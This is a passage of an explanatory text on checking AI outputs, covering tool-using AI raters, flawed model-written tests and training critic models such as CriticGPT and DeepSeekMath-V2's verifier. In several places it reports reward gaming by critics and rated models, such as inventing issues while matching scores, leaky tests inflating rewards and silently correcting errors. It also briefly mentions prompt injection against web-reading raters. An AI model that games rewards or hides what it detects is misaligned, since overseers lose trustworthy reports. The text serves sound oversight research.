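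Tests automate this comparison, but only for the cases they cover, and even professional test sets can have gaps. *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (2025) cites a finding that the original tests in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, cover too few unusual cases to reliably establish that code is correct.

A model could write more tests, but then the rater has to judge whether those tests are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, et al., 2026) studies assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. In one example, a function should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote an assertion that passes if the function returned False, or if the list contains two unequal numbers closer together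 than the threshold.

This check has two flaws, though it looks reasonable. It never tests the answer False, so a function that returns False for every list would always pass. It also requires the two numbers to be unequal so that it doesn't compare a number with itself, but it should compare their positions instead of their values. In the list [2.0, 2.0], the two numbers are as close as possible, but the check ignores the pair and rejects the correct output.

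In the experiment, 86 programmers judged assertions like this one. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Written explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, yet more confident than with no explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to see. A rater who thought to run the check on [2.0, 2.0] would see the second flaw immediately.

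Developers can also give such tools to AI raters, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did with code execution.

### Splitting a response into claims

A long response may need several kinds of check. The 500 answers collected for *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) contained an average of nearly ten separate claims each. Splitting an answer into its claims gives the rater a specific question to answer about each one.

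People can judge claims against search results fairly consistently. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three people decided whether search results supported each claim, contradicted it or were inconclusive, and all three agreed on 82% of 50 claims. The "inconclusive" option matters because failing to find support for a claim does not show that it is false.

A model can split a response into claims, but someone should check its work. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misrepresented the response, and the model missed three claims it should have extracted. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that models can produce incoherent, redundant or irrelevant claims. A rater also can't check a claim such as "he won it twice" without the sentence before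 it.

Splitting a response into smaller claims does not always make checking more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the claims' level of detail affects how well automatic verifiers work, and that the effect varies between verifiers. For human raters, every extra claim is another chance to make a mistake. If a rater judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all ten claims in a ten-claim response correctly is about 60%.

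Checking claims separately also misses omissions, and a list of true statements can still suggest a false conclusion, so the rater has to reread the full response before scoring it.

### A worked case

Suppose a user asks for some facts about Neptune and a Python function that calculates how many hours a radio signal takes to travel a given distance. A model replies:

> Voyager 2 flew past Neptune on 25 August 1989, and no other spacecraft has been there. Neptune has 14 known moons. Planetary scientists agree that it should be the target of the next large mission. A radio signal from Earth takes about four hours to arrive. The function `def signal_hours(km): return km / 300000 / 60` calculates the time in hours.

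The rater splits the response into six claims and chooses a check for each.

| Claim | Suitable check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 2 flew past on 25 August 1989 | A quotation from a reliable source | Correct |
| No other spacecraft has been there | A source that says so explicitly, or a complete list of missions | Correct |
| Neptune has 14 known moons | A recent source | Out of date, since astronomers announced two more in 2024 |
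| Scientists agree that Neptune should be next | A search for evidence on both sides | False: a 2022 survey by the US National Academies gave priority to a Uranus mission |
| A signal takes about four hours | Distance divided by the speed of light | Correct: 4.5 billion km at 300,000 km per second takes about 4.2 hours |
| The function returns the time in hours | Running it on a distance with a known answer | Wrong: it returns 250 for 4.5 billion km |

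Poorly chosen checks would have missed all three errors. An old encyclopedia page would support the incorrect number of moons, and an article by one scientist who wants a Neptune mission might seem to support the claim that scientists agree. The function would pass a test with a distance of zero, because travelling zero kilometres takes zero time in any unit.

The rater finds the bug by comparing the function's output with a hand calculation. The function divides seconds by 60 instead of 3,600, so it returns minutes. This should count heavily against the response, because the user specifically asked for hours.

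## Giving AI raters search and code execution

An AI rater is a language model that judges responses in place of a person. Without tools, it can use only the text it is given and what it learned in training.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. A user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared two attempts. It counted 23 Os in the first and 20 in the second, but said the second had more and chose it. A few lines of code gave the correct counts, 58 and 60, and showed that the second letter was not entirely in capitals.

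When an AI rater cannot tell whether an answer is right, it may judge by superficial features such as length, the order of the responses or resemblance to its own writing. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* asked AI raters to choose between correct solutions to hard programming problems and failed attempts by GPT-4. The raters chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance. The raters were also GPT models, and the researchers suspect that they favoured code resembling their own.

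### A system that chooses its own tools

The same study describes a system that gives an AI rater tools for checking facts through web search, checking code and checking maths. The system compares two responses in three steps.

1. **Choosing tools.** A model reads each response and answers set questions about it, such as whether running code might help. For the fact check, it also rates from 0 to 5 how likely a web search is to help.
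2. **Running them.** The system runs each suitable tool on each response.
3. **Deciding.** A model sees the user's request, both responses and the tools' results, then picks the better response and gives a reason.

If no tool suits either response, the system returns an ordinary AI rater's verdict. If tools suit only one response, it picks at random between the ordinary rater and the tools.

The fact check, adapted from an earlier method called SAFE, splits a response into single facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then searches the web, up to three times per fact by default, and a model decides whether the results support the fact. The last step receives a list of facts marked true or false.

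The code check uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run tests. The maths check uses the same interpreter with different instructions, because the code check did not work well on maths. The model that makes the final decision receives only the interpreter's final conclusion about the code, so it cannot check the quality of the tests.

### Where the tools helped

AI raters already score close to 100% on parts of the standard benchmarks, so the researchers built harder ones. For facts, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers planted one to three errors in one of the two answers. For code, they used 310 competition problems, each with a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. For maths, they used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems.

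The table compares ordinary AI raters with versions that used the tools. The short prompt only asks for the better response. ArenaHard is a longer, widely used prompt that also tells the rater to write its own answer for comparison.

| Task | Ordinary AI rater | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
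| Competition programming | GPT-3.5, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On the factual answers, the best versions with tools also beat non-expert human raters, who were right 76.8% of the time when they did not call a tie.

The programming result probably overstates the benefit. GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs and another source wrote the right ones, so a bias towards GPT-4's style pushed the ordinary raters below 50%. If both programs had come from the same model, these raters might have started near 50%, leaving less room for improvement.

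Tools did not help on every task. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, the system was right only about 56% of the time, and ArenaHard without tools beat every version that used them. On simple programming problems, where the better raters already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. The researchers suggest that running the code added noise.

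On chat and safety items, accuracy fell by less than two points. The system used the ordinary rater for 74% of these items, but sometimes it chose an unsuitable tool. In one kind of failure, the model should have refused a dangerous request, but the system checked the facts in both responses and rated the more accurate one above the refusal. The researchers examined 30 errors on chat and safety items where the system had used tools. It had chosen the wrong tool in nine, and in 18 the rater was wrong both with and without tools.

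### How much the prompt matters

On the factual answers, switching GPT-4o from the short prompt to the ArenaHard prompt raised its accuracy by 15 points, almost as much as adding the tools did. With the ArenaHard prompt, the tools added only two points. A developer should therefore try a better prompt first, since it costs far less.

The set steps also mattered. When the researchers gave GPT-4o search and code execution through OpenAI's standard interface, without those steps, accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of the four datasets they tested. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model also often failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the software could not read it.

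Whether tools improve overall accuracy depends on the mix of items. Suppose a developer rates only long factual answers and ordinary chat, and tools lower accuracy on chat by two points. With the short prompt, tools raise accuracy on factual answers by 18 points, so they help overall if more than 10% of the items are factual. With ArenaHard, the gain on factual answers is only two points, so more than half of the items would have to be factual.

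### Training raters to use tools

A developer can train the rater to decide when to call a tool, rather than prescribing the steps. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) tried this with a reward model called Themis. The paper used seven tools, including calculators and search engines, and a dataset of 15,000 examples.

In later tests, the external-validation researchers measured Themis's accuracy at 48.0% to 49.5%, no better than guessing. Themis's code tool needs ready-made tests, which most comparisons lack, and the researchers could not rule out a mistake in their own setup. But *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also found Themis close to chance, at 50.2% to 52.0% on three benchmarks.

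*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combined an ordinary reward model's score with separate checks of whether the response was factually correct and followed explicit instructions, such as a length limit.

Other recent systems train the rater with reinforcement learning. The rater judges the same pair of responses several times and can use tools each time. Training then makes the attempts that earn the highest rewards more likely. The developer needs to know which response is better, but does not have to write examples of how to check the responses.

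Xu and colleagues trained a rater called TIR-Judge to run code in this way, using about 26,000 comparisons. Its reward was

reward = c × (0.1 + 0.9 × t)

Here c is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if the output follows the required format and any code runs without errors within three calls, and 0 otherwise. A wrong verdict scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.1 if t is 0 and 1 if t is 1. For safety and general chat prompts, t is 1 only if the rater calls no tools, which discourages needless calls.

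The next table compares the original Qwen3-8B, the same model with a code tool but no extra training, and the version of TIR-Judge trained without examples from a stronger model.

| Benchmark | No tool | Tool without training | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (maths, knowledge, code and instructions) | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
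| CodeJudgeBench (code) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| RewardBench (mostly general) | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |

Giving the untrained model a code tool lowered its accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Training reversed this, though some of the improvement could have come from practice at judging rather than from the tool. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instructions, while the version without it was slightly better on chat and safety.

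In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter rater to search Wikipedia, arXiv (a site for research papers) and a medical database. They had a model answer each training question twice, with and without a source document, and treated the answer written with the document as the better one. This gave them over 27,000 comparisons without human labels.

During training, the AI rater OpenReward received a reward for each correct verdict. It also received a smaller bonus for choosing suitable tools, but only if the verdict was correct. Without the bonus, it stopped searching and guessed. When the researchers gave the bonus even for wrong verdicts, it searched far too much.

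On test questions made in the same way, OpenReward was 91.3% accurate, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o with search tools and 68.0% for a rater trained on the same comparisons without tools. But these tests measure whether a rater can recognise the answer written with access to a document, which is not quite the same as recognising the true one. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, barely above the 78.1% for a rater that had no tools but was trained on far more data.

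The survey by You and colleagues found "no uniform agentic advantage" when it compared raters that use tools or several separate checks with raters that only reason in text. On RM-Bench, which tests whether raters notice subtle errors despite differences in style, TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, versus 73.9% for the best text-only rater. The other systems with tools or separate checks scored lower than all three text-only raters. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objective answers, the survey lists TIR-Judge at 66.7% and the best text-only rater at 67.7%. But Xu and colleagues report 72.0% for TIR-Judge in their main results, which would put it first.

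Newer models still differ in how well they use tools. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI raters on whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could inspect the record with tools. The balanced accuracy of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The software around each model also changed, so tools may not explain the whole difference.

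### Unreliable evidence

The fact check in the external-validation study relies on the model to judge the search results and does not separately verify their sources. It also has to mark every fact true or false, even when the search is inconclusive, so it may mark a true but obscure fact as false.

Old evidence causes the opposite problem. OpenReward searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so it could accept claims that are no longer true.

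A rater with good evidence can still miss that a response misrepresents it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI raters on planted errors in the work of research agents. The best one, GPT-5.3-codex, was only 47.5% accurate at detecting errors in the final reports. Several leading models were better at detecting badly structured tool calls than statements that were unsupported or unfaithful to their sources.

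A rater can also misread a tool's output. *AJ-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to fix a bug in a program but changed something unrelated. The rater examined the code but still got the verdict wrong because it didn't know enough to identify the real bug. In another case, the agent never created a required file. The rater searched for the file, found it missing and concluded that the agent had failed, but the system recorded a pass. Developers should therefore check that recorded verdicts match the rater's reasoning.

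Web access also creates a security risk. The survey warns of prompt injection, in which a web page or other text contains instructions that change the behaviour of the rater reading it.

### Tests that are wrong or too weak

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, warns that the expected results in model-written tests can match the output of faulty code.

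*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a test might pass on buggy code. A "misguided" test has the buggy behaviour as its expected result, so it fails once someone fixes the code. Other tests are valid but do not expose the bug, so they pass both before and after the fix. Over 90% of the tests that passed on buggy code were of this second kind, so tests that miss the bug seem to be the more common problem. A misguided test does more damage, though, because the buggy program passes it and the correct one fails.

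*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each program by the number of model-written tests it passes. This usually works even when some tests are wrong, because incorrect programs rarely pass incorrect tests when there are many possible outputs. It can fail when many tests are wrong, the problem is ambiguous or the answer has only two possible values.

For example, suppose a function should report whether a number is prime, and a test wrongly lists 91 as prime. Every correct program fails the test, because 91 is 7 × 13, and every program that reports 91 as prime passes. Now suppose the function should return a number's smallest prime factor, and the test lists 13 instead of 7 for 91. A faulty program passes only if it returns 13.

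The model's tests may also overlook the same kinds of error that its code does. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests focus on mistakes typical of models and neglect some that people make, such as failing to handle numbers too large for the program to store.

Even established tests can reward wrong code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a small coding model using either the original tests from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, or a much larger set of extra tests. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time they appeared, and inflated the reward by 8.37 points without a matching improvement on separate tests. The larger set removed this inflation but did little to improve the model's coding.

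### The cost of each rating

The external-validation system can need dozens of model calls to compare two responses, while an ordinary AI rater can do it in one. If each response contains ten facts, the system makes 45 calls: two to choose tools, two to split the responses, 20 to rewrite the facts, 20 to judge them and one to decide. It also runs up to 60 web searches and makes any calls needed to write the search queries.

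Training can help raters use tools more efficiently. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge partly on its own successful attempts that were shortest or used the fewest tool calls, and report that it took no longer to run than text-only raters. *EAVer* (2026) trained a fact checker to group related claims and reuse evidence it had already found. It was the most accurate search-based system on both benchmarks when each type of verdict was given equal weight. It also made about a fifth as many searches as the system with the next fewest.

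Organising the checks better can also help. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system that checks an AI agent's work and relies on a claim only after confirming it at its source. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system cost 23% less than a rival and scored 0.96 to the rival's 0.92 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. In a separate test, it detected 97% of planted failures and wrongly flagged 2% of sound cases.

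## Training a model to write accurate critiques

A critic is harder to train than an AI rater that only picks the better response, because the critic has to name the flaw so that a person can check it. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an ordinary response, and a critique can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. The training methods differ mainly in what they reward.

### Imitating human critiques

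Saunders and colleagues trained the critic they tested on summaries in 2022 to imitate critiques written by raters. They first collected over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Each question called for a summary of one aspect of a text. Once a model could write these summaries, raters critiqued them, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the critiques. They repeated this over several rounds.

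In one example, a model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom and missed that the story takes place inside the video game Minecraft. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

The same model also learned to judge whether an answer had any flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. These judgements were needed because the model wrote a critique whenever asked, even if the answer was perfect. The first judgement could show whether to ask for a critique at all.

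Raters found the critiques helpful more often than those of a general-purpose model built on the same base, but much less often than critiques written by people. Larger models' summaries were harder to fault. Raters found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and over 30% of the strongest models'. The larger models were still better at criticising their own summaries. This trend was less clear on other tasks, and Saunders and colleagues do not claim that it will continue.

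Saunders and colleagues note that a critic trained to imitate raters' critiques is unlikely to write one that no rater would have written. Such a critic can save raters effort, but it may miss the same errors they do.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not name

A model might recognize that an answer is poor without being able to say why. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared three of a model's skills by measuring the quality of the answers each skill produced or selected.

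- **Generating:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discriminating:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each critique is, counting invalid ones as least serious, and keeps the answer with the less serious critique.

Suppose one of two summaries gives the wrong date for an event. Discriminating works if the model gives that summary a worse score for any reason, whereas critiquing works only if the critique identifies a real problem, because the person would dismiss a false complaint. If discriminating selects better answers than critiquing does, the model may have information about their quality that its critiques leave out.

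On the summaries and a type of logic puzzle, the models were better at discriminating (telling good answers from bad ones) than at critiquing. They were better at critiquing on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Larger models wrote better critiques, but on the summaries their critiquing still lagged behind their discriminating by about the same amount.

The gap doesn't prove that the model detects flaws it fails to describe. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of a rater whose summaries tend to be weak, without noticing any particular flaw. The comparison also slightly favours critiquing, because the model can offer criticisms it has little confidence in and leave the person to reject the bad ones.

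McAleese and colleagues found that critic models can catch bugs that classifiers miss. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's score therefore doesn't measure everything a model can detect.

More recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working and let the models continue. On school maths problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their working still led to a wrong one. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly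 corrected it in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer despite wrong working in 20.1%.

The silent corrections also appeared on a new, unpublished set of problems, which suggests that the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. They still appeared when the researchers hid the question and showed the model only the corrupted working, so the models were probably not ignoring the working and solving the problem again.

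Silent corrections were much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. On the original problems, wrong working led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of all cases. This figure exaggerates the contrast, because the working was rarely wrong. When the model with the 1.9% figure did make a mistake in its working, it still reached the right answer about 11% of the time. A model's own mistakes also tend to occur on problems it finds difficult, whereas an error like "3 + 4 = 6" is easy to spot. The experiment shows that models can detect an error without mentioning it, but not that they silently notice most of their own.

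### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. The procedure is similar to ChatGPT's, except that raters judge critiques instead of answers.

1. A rater edits a ChatGPT answer to plant a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. The same rater compares four critiques of the edited code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the rater's own description.
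3. A reward model learns these rankings, and the training algorithm optimises the critic against it.

In step 2, raters score each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it misses any severe problem and how good it is overall. The reward model learns from the overall ratings.

To keep the bugs from being too obvious, raters could run a critic on their edited code and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. They also updated the critic twice, so raters planted many of the bugs to fool an early version of CriticGPT.

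### Why planted bugs helped

Rating critiques is not necessarily easier than rating answers. In the earlier summarisation work, Saunders and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time on both tasks.

A rater who compares two critiques of an ordinary answer has to work out what is wrong with the code, which is the job the critic is supposed to help with. The rater may not notice that both critiques miss a serious bug, and may choose the better-written one. When the code contains a planted bug, the rater knows about at least one real flaw and can quickly see which critiques mention it.

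Planting bugs also ensures that each answer contains a flaw to find. Many ordinary answers have no severe flaw, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little about finding one. Because raters edit real ChatGPT answers, the code is more like what the critic will later review than code from an existing collection of bugs would be.

McAleese and colleagues tested this by training critics only on unedited answers. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs that raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The researchers suspect that the reward model was worse because raters disagreed about the unedited answers. They used GPT-4 to score this comparison and did not repeat it with human scorers.

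### What the critic achieved on its own

On errors that raters had previously found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's critiques equally often. On planted bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more bugs than the paid reviewers did.

The 63% figure is more relevant to everyday use because it comes from natural errors. But it measures which critique people preferred, not the share of errors the critic found.

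McAleese and colleagues also compared critique training with using a larger model. Larger versions of ChatGPT missed fewer planted bugs even without such training. The researchers extrapolated from this trend to estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. They call this estimate naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

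The basic version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT at finding ordinary errors. Training had made it more cautious and taught it to leave out several kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The production version of ChatGPT had also received more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a more similar scale, CriticGPT caught more of the ordinary errors and made fewer false or trivial complaints.

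Most of the code in these tests was short, and none of it spanned several files. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, which suits a mistake in a single line better than one caused by distant parts of a program interacting. The researchers did not test such bugs. They suggest training models to insert more realistic errors than people do.

Invented errors and trivial complaints also remained common. CriticGPT's critique of the `startswith()` answer identified the real security flaw, but it also included a complaint that the function opened files only for reading and that this could create vulnerabilities. The user had not asked to write to the files. A rater who accepted this complaint might mark the answer down for the wrong reason.

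### Balancing missed and invented errors

Longer critiques catch more errors but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues found the same pattern across models, with those that invented bugs more often also catching more real ones. They compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real errors that a critic reports, and precision, the share of reported errors that are real.

The researchers do not know which balance produces the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a separate model for each setting of the critic, which they considered too expensive.

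Their search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, instead lets a developer change the balance without retraining the critic. It works in five steps.

1. The software makes the critic begin by quoting part of the answer, then samples four critiques.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software makes the critic continue each of these with another quotation and comment, sampling four versions of each. This gives eight new critiques, of which it again keeps the best two.
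4. It repeats step 3 two more times.
5. It chooses the final critique from all those produced in any round.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the three later rounds produces eight, so the total is

4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28

The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

reward + b × number of quoted passages

Here the reward is the reward model's score, and b is the length bonus for each passage. An invented example shows how b changes the result.

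| Quoted passages | Reward | Total if b = 0 | Total if b = 0.2 | Total if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.3** | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | **3.4** |

The software chooses the shortest critique when there is no bonus and the longest when the bonus is large, even though the reward model gives the longest a much lower score. With a moderate bonus, it chooses the three-passage critique, whose extra comments lower the score only slightly.

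McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, in which CriticGPT's critiques quoted an average of two, three, four or five passages, and used the setting with four for most of their results. When they applied the same search to ChatGPT, its critiques became more thorough but never reached high precision. The search also depends on the reward model, so it will tend to keep a convincing invented error if the reward model gives it a high score.

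### How often a flagged answer is really flawed

The right balance also depends on what share of the answers are flawed. Suppose a critic catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. The table shows how this critic would do on 2,000 answers.

| | 20% of answers flawed | 5% of answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 400 | 100 |
| Flawed answers flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Sound answers flagged | 240 | 285 |
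| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 22% |

The critic is equally good in both columns. In the second, there are simply fewer flawed answers to find and more sound ones to flag by mistake. In general, if p is the share of answers that are flawed, c the share of flawed answers that the critic catches and f the share of sound answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

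The same critic's flags therefore become less reliable as the model it reviews improves. If only 5% of answers were flawed, the critic would have to cut its false flags from 15% of sound answers to about 3% to keep 57% of its flags correct.

A more cautious critic might catch only 60% of flawed answers and flag 3% of sound ones. If 100 of 2,000 answers were flawed, it would produce 60 correct flags and 57 false ones, so just over half its flags would be right. But it would miss 40 flawed answers, compared with 20 for the less cautious critic. Which critic is better depends on how easily raters can recognise a false flag.

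To estimate how many of a critic's flags will be right, developers need to know how often it flags sound answers and roughly how common flawed answers are in the work it will review. A test made up only of answers with planted bugs cannot measure how often the critic flags sound ones.

### Rewarding the right verdict

When a developer knows which answers are correct, it can reward a critic for reaching the right verdict without paying people to compare critiques. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for maths in *Critique to Verify*. They gave a small model a correct solution and another model's attempt, and told it to explain what was right or wrong with the attempt without mentioning the correct solution. They kept only the critiques with the right verdict, trained a critic to imitate them and then used reinforcement learning to improve its verdicts.

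Most of the solutions in their data were wrong, so a critic trained on it with reinforcement learning tended to call every solution wrong. They prevented this by using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

To test the critic, the researchers had a model write 16 solutions to each problem. The critic wrote 16 critiques of each solution, and solutions it judged correct more often counted for more in a vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the vote was right on 63.0% of problems, compared with 61.8% when every solution counted equally. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 58.2%. These gains are modest for 256 critiques per problem. With the smaller model, a critic trained only by imitation did no better than counting every solution equally.

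Imitation may still be a necessary first step. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a small critic to find places where a model had misread a table, rewarding it for correct verdicts. When training started with reinforcement learning, the critic produced malformed output, such as repeated tags around its judgement. Training it first to imitate a stronger model's critiques taught it the format and made reinforcement learning more stable.

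A critic can give a correct verdict with an incorrect explanation. If it says a solution is wrong because of step 3, it earns the full reward even if step 3 is fine and the error is in step 7. The filter that Yang and colleagues used has the same weakness because it checks only the verdict. This is a serious problem for raters who rely on the explanation.

### Checking that the reported issues exist

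In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to check their critic's complaints. The critic, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists any issues and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. At first, the verifier's reward was

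reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the verifier could invent an issue in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward, provided its score matched the expert's.

The researchers then had experts judge the verifier's analyses and trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those judgements. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, m, is also 0, 0.5 or 1, and it becomes part of the verifier's reward:

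reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it omits a minor case. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but marks a correct step as an error. Its first reward would be 1. If the meta-verifier detects the mistake and sets m to 0, the new reward is 0. If the verifier instead reports the omitted case but gives the proof 0, it can earn at most 0.5.

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts, including any mistakes it tends to miss.

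The reward also does not require the verifier to list every issue. If a proof has two fatal errors, a verifier that reports only one can still give the correct score of 0 and support it with a real issue. This may be enough to reject the proof, but a person who fixed only the reported error would still have a broken proof.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the proof-writing model improves, its errors become harder to find, and experts need more time to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling by running the verifier several times on each proof. When one of the verifier's analyses reports an issue, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and it counts as valid if most checks confirm it.

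A proof's label is the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses giving that score are valid. If the checks confirm none of the issues raised in the analyses, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

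The method assumes that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one, and that if a proof contains an error, at least some of the analyses will find it. If they all miss it, the proof gets a perfect label, and the next verifier learns to miss it too.

The researchers also trained the proof-writing model to criticise its own work. Without this training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the quality of the self-criticism at 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof and criticised it accurately could receive 0.24, while one that rated the same proof as perfect would receive nothing.

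In tests with a large amount of computing power, the final model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, analysed each proof 64 times and used the critiques to improve the proofs. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results suggest that the critiques guided the search for proofs well, but they do not measure how often the critic reported issues that did not exist.

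Later work has used similar rewards. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a critic must explain why an image is wrong, and another model checks whether the explanation identifies a real problem. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares a critic's complaints about a proof with errors that experts have marked. Its checker assesses whether the critic found the first fatal error, missed other relevant errors or invented any. This is stricter than checking only the reported issues, but experts have to mark the errors first.

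### Rewarding critiques that improve the answer

Another way to judge a critique is to see whether it helps a model correct its answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to work with a second model, the actor. The actor answers a maths question, the critic comments, and the actor tries again. Because the correct answer is known, software can score both attempts.

The researchers first rewarded the critic based only on the actor's attempts, either for a correct second attempt or for improvement between the two attempts. Both rewards made the critic too conservative. It encouraged the actor to keep its answer, which preserved correct answers but left many wrong ones unchanged.

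They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 for a wrong second attempt. This made the critic too aggressive. It helped the actor correct more wrong answers but also led the actor to abandon more right ones. Each of these rewards made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

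Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for correctly judging the actor's first answer and 0 otherwise. In the second, its reward is

reward = r + 0.2 × d

where r is 1 if the actor's second answer is correct and d is 1 if the critic's verdict on the first answer is correct. Both are otherwise 0. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model helps preserve its judgement.

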